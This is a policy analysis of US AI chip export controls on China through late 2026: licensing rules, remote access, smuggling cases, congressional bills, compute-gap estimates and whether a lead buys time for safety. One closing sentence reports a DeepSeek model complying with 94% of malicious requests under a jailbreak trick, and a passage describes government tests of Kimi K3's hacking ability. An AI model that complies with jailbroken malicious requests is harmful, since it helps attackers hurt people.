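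The Trump administration was at first stricter than its predecessor about the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the chip to China, which stopped sales. In July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. The chip had not changed, so the reversal reflected a different judgement about trade and strategy.

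The H200 followed in December 2025, when Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. BIS put this into its regulations in January 2026 by moving chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if they scored below 21,000 and their memory could transfer less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Sellers also had to certify that American customers would not face a shortage, have a laboratory in the United States test the chips, and send China no more than half as many of each chip as they sold to American customers.

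The differences between the chips are large:

| Nvidia chip | Approximate score (TPP) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,400 | 96 GB | 4.0 terabytes a second |
| H200 | 15,800 | 141 GB | 4.8 terabytes a second |
| B200, of the Blackwell generation | 36,000 | up to 192 GB | 8.0 terabytes a second |

By this score, the H200 is between six and seven times as powerful as the H20, and the B200 is a little more than twice as powerful as the H200. The score understates the H20's power for some purposes. Training a model mostly requires fast calculation, at which the H20 is poor. But a trained model writes its answer piece by piece and rereads its parameters from memory for each piece, so its speed often depends on memory speed, and the H20's is close to the H200's. The January rule also limits memory speed, which partly addresses this problem. The B200 exceeds both of the rule's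 limits, so Blackwell chips stayed under the presumption of denial.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS filed its next major rule on 16 November 2026. It is an "interim final rule", so it took effect when it was published three days later, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. BIS usually drafts its own rules, but its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits this one to the Treasury and the National Security Council. An executive order told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term here refers to ordinary AI chips, not to the superhuman systems that safety advocates fear.

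The rule mainly covers remote access. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by renting through a Singaporean subsidiary.

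"Significant" means a combined score above 12 million, which is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. The training run in this report's first example would take 760 H200s more than 18 years, so the threshold leaves room for small projects but almost none for training a frontier model. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if they are networked to work as one. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected data centres. This would help little with one large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it could work well for serving a finished model to customers.

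Two features weaken the rule somewhat. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people. The same chips can also train language models, so limiting the exemption to recommender systems depends on the data centre knowing what its customer is running. Because the rule applies to chip exports, it also seems not to cover a data centre in Virginia that rents out chips that never left the country.

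Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge their applications case by case. Morrison Foerster warns that the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether some of these older arrangements were legal.

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The legal text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), cites their "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", the movement of controlled chips to a forbidden buyer through a third party or country. American-owned data centres in the five countries do not need this licence if the seller files certain reports, though the rule on renting to Chinese customers still covers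 them. The bureau also threatens any government that tolerates evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on its own purchases.

Foreign foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, also face stricter checks. Without them, a Chinese designer could have advanced chips made abroad instead of buying from Nvidia. A January 2025 rule requires a foundry to presume that an advanced chip it makes is a controlled AI chip unless it has grounds to conclude otherwise. BIS introduced this presumption after a component made by the Taiwanese foundry TSMC was found in an AI processor from the Chinese company Huawei. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

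The rule loosens controls in one respect, because BIS removed the special category for exports of model weights along with the Diffusion Rule. An American company that withheld chips from a foreign customer could therefore face fewer obstacles to sending that customer a trained model.

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule as "an important step", according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Safety advocates who want to withhold chips from China had also wanted the loophole closed.

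### Megaspeed and Nvidia

A week after filing the rule, BIS added Megaspeed International and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents out computing power and had been one of Nvidia's largest customers. *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these were the first additions to the list since October 2025. American companies now need a licence to supply any of the seven with goods or technology covered by the export regulations, and BIS will refuse applications by default.

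The listing does not establish that anyone smuggled chips, because officials can list a company on reasonable suspicion, a lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the official reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Accounts differ on who owns one of the seven companies, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, describes all six other companies as related to Megaspeed, while *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) identifies Apex as a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba.

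US officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company, and a month later Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no-sell" list. BIS acted about 17 months after that. By then the Justice Department had taken over the investigation as a criminal matter.

On 8 December 2026 federal prosecutors in New York added a Chinese businessman to an existing case against people connected with Super Micro Computer, an American server maker. According to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), prosecutors allege that he used his own companies to hide that orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. They also allege that the scheme used replica servers to pass American inspections after the real ones had gone to China. No court has yet ruled on the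 allegations. If they are true, inspectors could verify that a server was present but not that it was the right one.

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in mid-November over matters that included his personal ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him on 23 November, hours before the Commerce Department posted the listing. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that US officials have accused the former Megaspeed executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress in early December that he had not shared sensitive information.

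Huang had long been the best-known opponent of tighter chip controls, and the affair weakened his side in Congress. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, led a successful campaign to remove the Gain AI Act, an earlier set of chip restrictions, from the annual defence bill. This time lawmakers of both parties questioned whether Nvidia's leaders had complied with the law. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that their criticism pushed a new package of restrictions forward, although the bills had been in preparation for months.

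If the Megaspeed allegations are true and smugglers moved chips to China through Southeast Asia, Congress has a reason to make companies track their chips. The allegations are a much weaker argument for stopping Nvidia from selling Blackwell chips to Chinese companies openly and under licence. Accelerationists could even argue that legal sales would reduce the demand for smuggled chips. The case for banning such sales has to rest on what China would do with the chips.

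### The bills before Congress

Three of the four main chip bills are in the defence bill that a senior House Republican published on 8 December:

| Bill | What it would do | In the House defence bill? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress power over advanced chip exports | Yes |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their chips, to combat smuggling | Yes |
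| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Yes, in a softer form |
| Remote Access Security Act | Bring remote access to controlled chips directly under export-control law | Not among the three named bills, but the defence bill covers the same subject |

The AI Overwatch Act would change little about Blackwell sales in the short run, since BIS already presumes it should refuse them. It matters because a president could no longer reverse that policy alone, as happened with the H20 and H200. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, points out that the government still allows H200 sales case by case, and that the ban targets Blackwell, the generation above. If the ban began in January 2027, its minimum term would end in mid-2028, by which time Lifland and colleagues think a superhuman AI researcher will probably have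 arrived.

The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling through tracking, which could reveal that a chip sold to Malaysia is in Shenzhen even if nobody suspected the buyer. The Entity List, by contrast, works only once officials know whom to suspect. Nvidia has resisted tracking requirements, partly on the grounds that remote monitoring features could give hackers a way in.

Lawmakers weakened the MATCH Act during negotiations. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the new version would still stop companies from exporting to China several critical chipmaking machines that use American technology and can be sold there today. That would affect ASML as well as American manufacturers. It would affect China more slowly than a ban on chips, because Chinese factories could keep using the machines they already own.

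The Remote Access Security Act passed the House as a separate bill in January 2026. It addresses a legal weakness in the November rule. Export law was written for goods and technology that move between places, so BIS has had to regulate renting indirectly, by controlling the delivery of chips to data centres. The act would let BIS regulate rentals directly. According to McGuire, the defence bill would order the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access. That would give the policy a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to drop.

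None of these provisions was law by 9 December 2026. The House had not yet voted on its text but could do so that week. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the defence bill on 8 December. Both chambers must pass the same version before it goes to Trump, whose White House helped defeat the previous year's restrictions. He would have to veto the whole defence bill to stop these provisions, and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

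## Whether the controls hold China back

Supporters of the chip provisions in the defence bill believe that Chinese companies would build much better AI if they could get more American chips. Withholding the chips preserves an American lead only if four premises are true:

1. Compute limits how capable a frontier model can be.
2. China cannot soon replace American chips with its own.
3. The United States can enforce its rules.
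4. The resulting lead is long enough to matter.

Huang and other accelerationists who want to sell have a rival argument, which needs three premises:

1. Chinese companies would buy American chips.
2. Those sales would take customers away from Chinese chipmakers and slow them down.
3. China's dependence would give Washington leverage worth more than the compute China gains.

Refuting one argument does not prove the other. Controls might barely slow China, and sales might still bring Washington no leverage.

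### Whether compute limits capability

Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, argues that compute is probably the decisive factor because a developer with more of it can train larger models, run more experiments and serve more users. The need for compute is also growing. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites experts who think a frontier model could need millions by 2030.

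Critics usually respond by citing DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model roughly matched a leading OpenAI model in January 2025. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that either DeepSeek managed without restricted chips, so compute matters less than the US government thinks, or it obtained them, so the controls don't work.

The dilemma leaves out the chips China already had. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from the safety side, says DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals trained mainly on American chips they had stockpiled before the controls or smuggled in afterwards. Stockpiles run out, and smuggling is as much a reason to enforce the controls better as to drop them.

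The critics are right that compute is not a fixed barrier. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. The Chinese company Moonshot used about a fifth as many to train Kimi K2 Thinking, a far more capable model released in November 2025. Better methods let every developer do more with the same chips, but American companies apply them to more chips, so a company with little compute can keep improving and still stay behind.

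Astral Codex Ten also claims that Chinese developers are no more efficient than American ones. One comparison in Epoch AI's data is evidence against this. In mid-2025 Alibaba and OpenAI each released an open-weight model trained with just under 5 × 10²⁴ operations, and Alibaba's scored higher. But OpenAI's was not its best model. And if a developer trained its model on answers copied from another company's model, the count leaves out the compute used to build that other model.

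### Chinese chip production

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022), and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei would therefore produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

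Huawei's main problem is high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that sit beside a processor and supply it with data. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made stacks. Half use a slower kind of memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign stacks that Chinese companies smuggled or stockpiled before controls on them took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about one million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output. Even if it smuggled ten times as much memory as China could supply, it would reach about 11%.

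CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar conclusion. It projects that Huawei's computing power would fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even if Huawei made four million chips that year, an assumption the paper calls very aggressive.

These estimates leave out Chinese chip designers other than Huawei. Epoch AI assumes those designers will take about a third of the leading Chinese memory maker's output by 2028. Counting them might raise the Chinese total by half, but it would still be very small beside Nvidia's. Huawei also makes up for weak chips by connecting thousands of them, and its newest chip may be about as good value as Nvidia's for work limited by memory speed. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year by 2030, which would still be less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make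 in 2028.

A share of Nvidia's output is also a poor measure of what China can do in absolute terms. The illustrative frontier training run described earlier would need about 50,000 H100s, and Huawei's production for 2026 is equivalent to more than 17 times that many. On paper, China already makes enough chips to train a very large model, but not enough to run as many experiments and serve as many customers as American companies do.

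Training on Huawei's chips has been difficult. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them but went back to Nvidia's chips after engineers sent by Huawei could not complete a training run. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes the difficulty to unstable, poorly documented software and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years.

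### Smuggled and rented chips

The premise that the United States can enforce its rules has held up worst so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The researchers made the estimate in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists said had gone missing on the way to legitimate buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusted that total for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Second, they multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each seemed to sell. The two methods gave central figures of 530,000 and 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. They guessed that investigators detect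 about a quarter, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the value of the smuggling at $11 billion or more in 2026 and says that over 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That would be roughly a million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling.

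Nanos and colleagues acknowledge that trade records can be misleading. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it first went, so their figures would differ even if nobody broke the law. The category also includes ordinary servers, but Nanos and colleagues conclude that many of the machines hold AI chips because the average price is $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for an ordinary server.

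Renting chips may matter even more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access at one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the 2026 figure is right, rented chips gave Chinese companies more computing power that year than Huawei's entire output. Most of this renting was legal until November.

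| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's production | 880,000 | 2026 |
| Smuggled chips | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) | Total to the end of 2025 |
| Remote access | 1 million | 2026 |
| Nvidia's production, for comparison | 23 million | 2026 |

The rows cover different periods, so they do not add up to a total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* put the total at about 2.7 million by counting chips, including rented ones, and at 2.8 million by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. The second estimate's author knew the first result and admits to much guesswork, so the close match is weak confirmation.

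Accelerationists can fairly argue that rules this easy to evade mostly penalize honest sellers. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* adds that officials cannot track chips at scale and that buyers can hide behind subsidiaries. But the government has not tried very hard to enforce the rules. Astral Codex Ten puts the BIS budget for this work at about $50 million a year, which is small compared with a trade worth billions.

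The reaction to the November rule suggests that stricter enforcement can have a quick effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for such projects. They add that Chinese companies may build their own data centres in the United States, which the rule does not seem to cover.

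### Kimi K3 and distillation

If the controls work, Chinese models should lag behind American ones. They do, but usually by months rather than years. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14.

CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier that spring. On the tests DeepSeek reported, the model seemed only about two months behind. V4 trailed most on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, some of which were private. It scored 96% in one mathematics competition, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on a private programming test.

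On 16 July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. It also finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a general ranking while costing 40% less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

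K3 did much worse at hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which models tried to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, so a model that trails the frontier can still be dangerous.

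Distillation may explain K3's uneven results. A developer sends another company's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than discovering the same skills from scratch. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so a model trained on their answers would learn less about hacking than about web design. K3's results fit this explanation but do not prove the accusation, because Moonshot may have put less effort into training K3 to hack.

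Both sides cite K3, and it gives each of them some support. Three and a half years of controls had not stopped a Chinese company from coming within months of the frontier. But K3 is poor evidence that China can do without American technology. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that K3 drew officials' attention to the chips Chinese companies were legally renting abroad. If Moonshot also learned from Claude's answers, K3 depended on American models as well as American chips, and chip controls alone could not have kept Moonshot from using those models.

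By late November the United States was trying to block smuggling, renting and distillation all at once. Parekh described the American lead as growing from between three and six months to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gave nine months as the upper end. Both figures are expectations, because the companies had very little time to train new models after the rule took effect.

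In rankings from the autumn, the gap between American and Chinese models depended heavily on the test used. On 9 October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at a record low of about 3%. Two months later, the Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. The index's publisher had made its tests harder in late October by adding more long programming and research tasks. The same Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version and twelfth on the new one. 祁 thinks the new tests are closer to the work that now matters. If so, the older rankings understated the American lead. None of these comparisons includes unreleased models.

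### Rhodium's scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how policy might change the compute gap, which is American AI compute divided by the AI compute available to Chinese companies. In its looser scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. In its stricter scenario, the government stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for H200 sales.

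| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

Even Rhodium's looser scenario assumes that the US government closes the routes for chip smuggling and unregulated renting, because a deal on official access is worth little to Washington if Chinese companies can get the same chips without one.

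Even if Huang is entirely right that strict controls make Chinese production grow fast and looser ones keep it slow, Rhodium's figures put the compute gap in 2030 at 5 times under either policy, but strict controls would give the United States a larger lead in 2027. Selling never produces a larger gap than withholding in these figures, so Huang's argument has to rest on benefits the table doesn't measure, such as revenue and leverage, or on what happens after 2030.

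Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled path between the two scenarios, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep changing. China would then continue building its own industry, while the United States would get neither the full lead nor the full revenue.

### Turning a compute gap into time

A gap of 12 times sounds enormous, but compute grows so fast that the lead in time is much shorter. If American compute grows g-fold each year, then t years ago it was smaller by a factor of gᵗ. To find out when the United States had as much as China has now, set gᵗ equal to the gap and solve for t:

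years = ln(gap) / ln(g)

Assuming growth of 4.5 times a year, widening the gap from 6 times to 12 times adds about five and a half months (ln(2) / ln(4.5) = 0.46 years).

That growth rate, 4.5-fold a year, now looks too high for total compute. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At 2.6-fold growth, doubling the gap adds nearly nine months to China's lag. The same gap means a longer lag when growth is slower, because China needs more time to reach the level the United States has already passed. Epoch AI also finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so 4.5 is still reasonable for that capacity, provided the gap is also measured in capacity to run agents.

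However, the formula exaggerates the US lead in capability. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly 7. At 2.6-fold annual growth, that ratio implies a lead of two years, but most measures of actual models show a lead of less than one year.

Better methods probably explain much of the difference. Suppose both countries have these methods, and they cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. A Chinese company then catches up with an old American model both by getting more chips and because matching that model takes fewer chips each year. Its effective compute grows by a factor of 2.6 × 3 = 7.8 a year.

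| Assumption | Yearly growth | Lead from a gap of 7 | Added by doubling the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 4.5 times | 15 months | 5.5 months |
| Compute capacity today | 2.6 times | 24 months | 9 months |
| Compute and shared methods | 7.8 times | 11 months | 4 months |

The last row comes closest to the gap that testers observe, though the threefold gain from methods is only an illustration. On that basis, strict policy would make the American lead in 2030 about seven months longer than looser policy would if Chinese production grows slowly, and about three months longer if it grows fast.

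Even this version assumes steady growth and treats each country's compute as one pool. But several American companies divide their country's compute and use much of it to serve customers. If the Chinese government concentrated its chips in one project, it could come closer to the United States than the national totals suggest. Distillation and theft shorten the lead further, because neither requires China to match American compute.

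Whether a gap of four to nine months is enough depends on when the most important systems arrive. If Lifland and colleagues are right to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the gap that year matters most, and strict controls have their clearest effect then. If AI's effects come slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a few months matter little compared with the strength of China's chip industry in the 2030s.

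### The case for selling

Chinese companies want American chips. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 ban, by Epoch AI's count, and buyers on the grey market can pay up to twice the normal price.

The weaker premise is that selling chips to China would slow Chinese chipmakers. Huawei's sales are currently limited by a shortage of memory rather than by demand. If Alibaba bought Nvidia chips instead, Huawei would probably sell just as many of its own to other customers, at least until Chinese memory production catches up later in the decade. Astral Codex Ten argues that Beijing would keep its chipmakers in business even if they lost sales, because self-sufficiency is a national goal and the government does not have to let the cheapest supplier win.

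Huang's side has a better argument about software. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia improved its software by working with demanding customers who exposed the faults. Controls push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, where they could help Huawei improve its software in the same way. Selling them Nvidia chips would delay that process even if Huawei made just as many chips. The process has barely begun, and Huawei's software is still years behind Nvidia's.

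Washington can stop future chip shipments but cannot take back chips already delivered, which weakens the argument that sales give it leverage. IFP, a think tank that opposes the sales, notes that developers have used each generation of chips to train frontier models for about four years. Renting avoids this problem because an American cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. Rhodium's looser scenario is therefore a better way to gain leverage than selling chips outright, as Huang prefers.

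China has leverage as well. Phenomenal World describes how Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths and other critical minerals in October 2025, even though Washington had agreed months earlier to resume H20 sales. Each time Washington uses its own leverage, as it did when it blocked the H20, it gives Chinese companies another reason to look for a supplier at home.

The compute that China would gain is easier to estimate than this uncertain benefit. IFP calculated that the United States would add 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, but less than 4 times as much if Nvidia could sell the B30A, a reduced version of its Blackwell chip, there. These figures cover one year's new chips, so they are not comparable with Rhodium's. Leverage would have to be very valuable to make up for losing that much of the American lead.

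Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, rejects the whole framework in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He argues that Washington holds three false beliefs: that AI is a weapon in a race with one winner, that controlling chips can hold back China's digital sector, and that barriers protect American leadership better than open competition does. He compares chip controls with the US government's attempt to restrict encryption in the 1990s, which it abandoned after businesses and civil groups revolted.

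The comparison with encryption is weak on the most important point, because encryption is software that anyone can copy, while advanced chips come from a handful of factories that cost billions of dollars. Mueller is more persuasive when he says that the controls can work only by covering more and more of the digital economy. They began in 2022 with chips and the machines that make them, and by November 2026 they also covered who may rent a data centre in Malaysia. They could extend to models next. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American infrastructure helps Chinese models to spread, because any cloud company can host an open-weight model for its own customers.

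The controls also have costs that a compute gap does not measure. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the disruption to chip companies and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, without giving a breakdown, and argues that it leaves them with less to spend on research. Nvidia's rapid progress since 2022 suggests that lost sales in China have not crippled its research, though smaller suppliers may have suffered more.

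### If Beijing discourages purchases anyway

Beijing also decides whether China gets American chips, but both arguments are based on the assumption that only Washington does. In July 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he wanted Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark angered Chinese officials so much that they told developers not to buy H20s. A few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

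If Beijing keeps to that policy, all three premises of the case for selling fail, because chips that nobody buys cannot take customers from Huawei or create dependence. Mueller says that American controls drive Chinese companies to domestic suppliers, but also that Beijing was already steering them away from Nvidia. If Beijing would do so even without the controls, lifting them would win back few customers. He could answer that Beijing acts this way because the controls made American supply unreliable. The timing is consistent with that, since the Chinese ban came only months after the American one.

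The case for controls is also weaker, because a ban on official sales achieves little if the buyer's own government forbids the purchase. Controls on smuggling, renting and memory would still matter, because Chinese companies have used all three to get around the shortage. Controls on chipmaking machines would also matter, because they limit how fast Huawei can supply the missing chips.

Beijing's policy could also change with its needs. It could approve Blackwell chips for the few companies training frontier models while reserving the rest of the market for Huawei. China would then get the compute it most needs, and its chipmakers would keep most of their customers. An American offer to sell gives Beijing that option, and Washington could not make it buy the chips that would hurt Huawei.

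## Whether chip controls make AI safer

Safety advocates disagree about whether export controls would make a catastrophe less likely, even if the controls lengthened the American lead by several months. Amodei wants to withhold chips so that American companies have enough of a lead to slow down. Some people who fear AI at least as much as he does would rather sell the chips to China. They think that any useful slowdown must include China, and that Beijing won't agree to one with a government that is trying to hold it back.

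### A lead as time for caution

According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Amodei's September essay argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead Chinese projects, because slowing any further would let those projects pull ahead. Amodei had already made an early version of this argument in February 2025. He told ChinaTalk that people who warned China would "just jump ahead" of a regulated America were "absolutely correct", and his solution was to keep China behind.

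Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, adds that a close race would pressure companies in both countries to release models before testing them properly, and make governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic thinks tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It also expects safety talks with China to go best while that lead is large.

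The claim about close races is plausible, since accelerationists regularly cite China when they oppose AI rules. But a small lead does not rule out caution. OpenAI paused training its most capable models in September 2026, two months after at least one American analyst concluded from Kimi K3 that China had caught up.

### What a 180-day lead buys

Suppose a leader is 180 days ahead of a follower and needs another 360 days of work to reach a dangerous capability. Each of its waits lasts 75 days, the middle of the range Amodei proposed for legislation. For simplicity, the leader makes no progress while it waits, although a real company would keep working with its older models.

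If the follower keeps up its normal pace and cannot copy the leader, a leader with a 180-day lead can wait 75 days twice and still be 30 days ahead. A third wait would put it 45 days behind.

Copying means that each wait uses up more of the lead. Suppose that stolen methods and distilled answers let the follower move at twice the normal speed through ground the leader has already covered. The follower then gains 150 days during each 75-day wait, and the lead is long enough for only 1.2 waits. The table shows when each side reaches the dangerous capability if the leader takes its waits at the start.

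| Case | Leader arrives | Follower arrives |
|---|---|---|
| No copying, no waits | Day 360 | Day 540 |
| No copying, two waits | Day 510 | Day 540 |
| No copying, leader doubles its speed | Day 180 | Day 540 |
| Copying, no waits | Day 360 | Day 360 |
| Copying, one wait | Day 435 | Day 435 |
| Copying, two waits | Day 510 | Day 450 |

When the follower can copy the leader, the lead disappears even if the leader never waits. Waiting once therefore doesn't change the leader's final ranking, and it gives safety researchers 75 more days. Waiting a second time lets the follower arrive first.

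A leader that uses its advantage to go faster leaves safety researchers only 180 days, compared with 510 if it takes two waits. It would still be 360 days ahead when it reached the danger point, enough for 4.8 waits, so in principle it could race first and be careful later. This approach has some merit, because researchers learn more from models that are close to the dangerous ones. But it works only if the leader recognises the danger point and stops there, and if nobody steals its work in the meantime.

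A follower that could only copy would not overtake the leader. It would catch up during a long pause by the leader and then have nothing left to copy. *America First* suggests that slowing American companies might therefore also slow open models elsewhere, though it calls this speculation. Chinese companies do plenty of their own research, so they would not stop completely.

The example also shows how long a lead Amodei needs. He hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, and one year equals nearly five of the example's waits. A 180-day lead is too short for that, but Anthropic's 12 to 24 months could be enough. Neither lead would cover the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks necessary, since even three years would equal more than 14 waits.

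Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that measuring the American advantage in months understates it. He puts US compute at nine times China's and says that more compute will mean faster progress as AI systems do more of the research. If a shortage of chips halved the follower's pace, the 180-day lead in the example would cover 4.8 waits, assuming no copying. This is a better argument for controls than the size of the current lead, because it depends on how fast China moves while America waits. Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail, including China pooling its compute in one project and the export controls breaking down.

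### Whether Washington would use the lead for safety

The United States can spend its lead on caution only if all its frontier companies slow down together, and that probably takes a law.

On the day he met Xi Jinping in November, President Trump said he opposed strong regulations to "control and suppress" superintelligence and added, "Frankly, I won't allow that", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defends America's AI lead as protection against dangerous Chinese models rather than as time to test American ones.

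The controls therefore protect a lead that the current administration intends to keep. OpenAI and Anthropic have each voluntarily given up a little of that lead, and the new Congress may try to require companies to give up more. But anyone who supports the controls for safety's sake is relying on a later decision to give up some of the lead, and the controls do nothing to bring that decision about.

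### Whether fewer developers are safer

If fewer companies can build frontier models, fewer have to agree before everyone slows down. Anthropic also argues that Chinese companies are less careful. It reports that as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. In a US government test that used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

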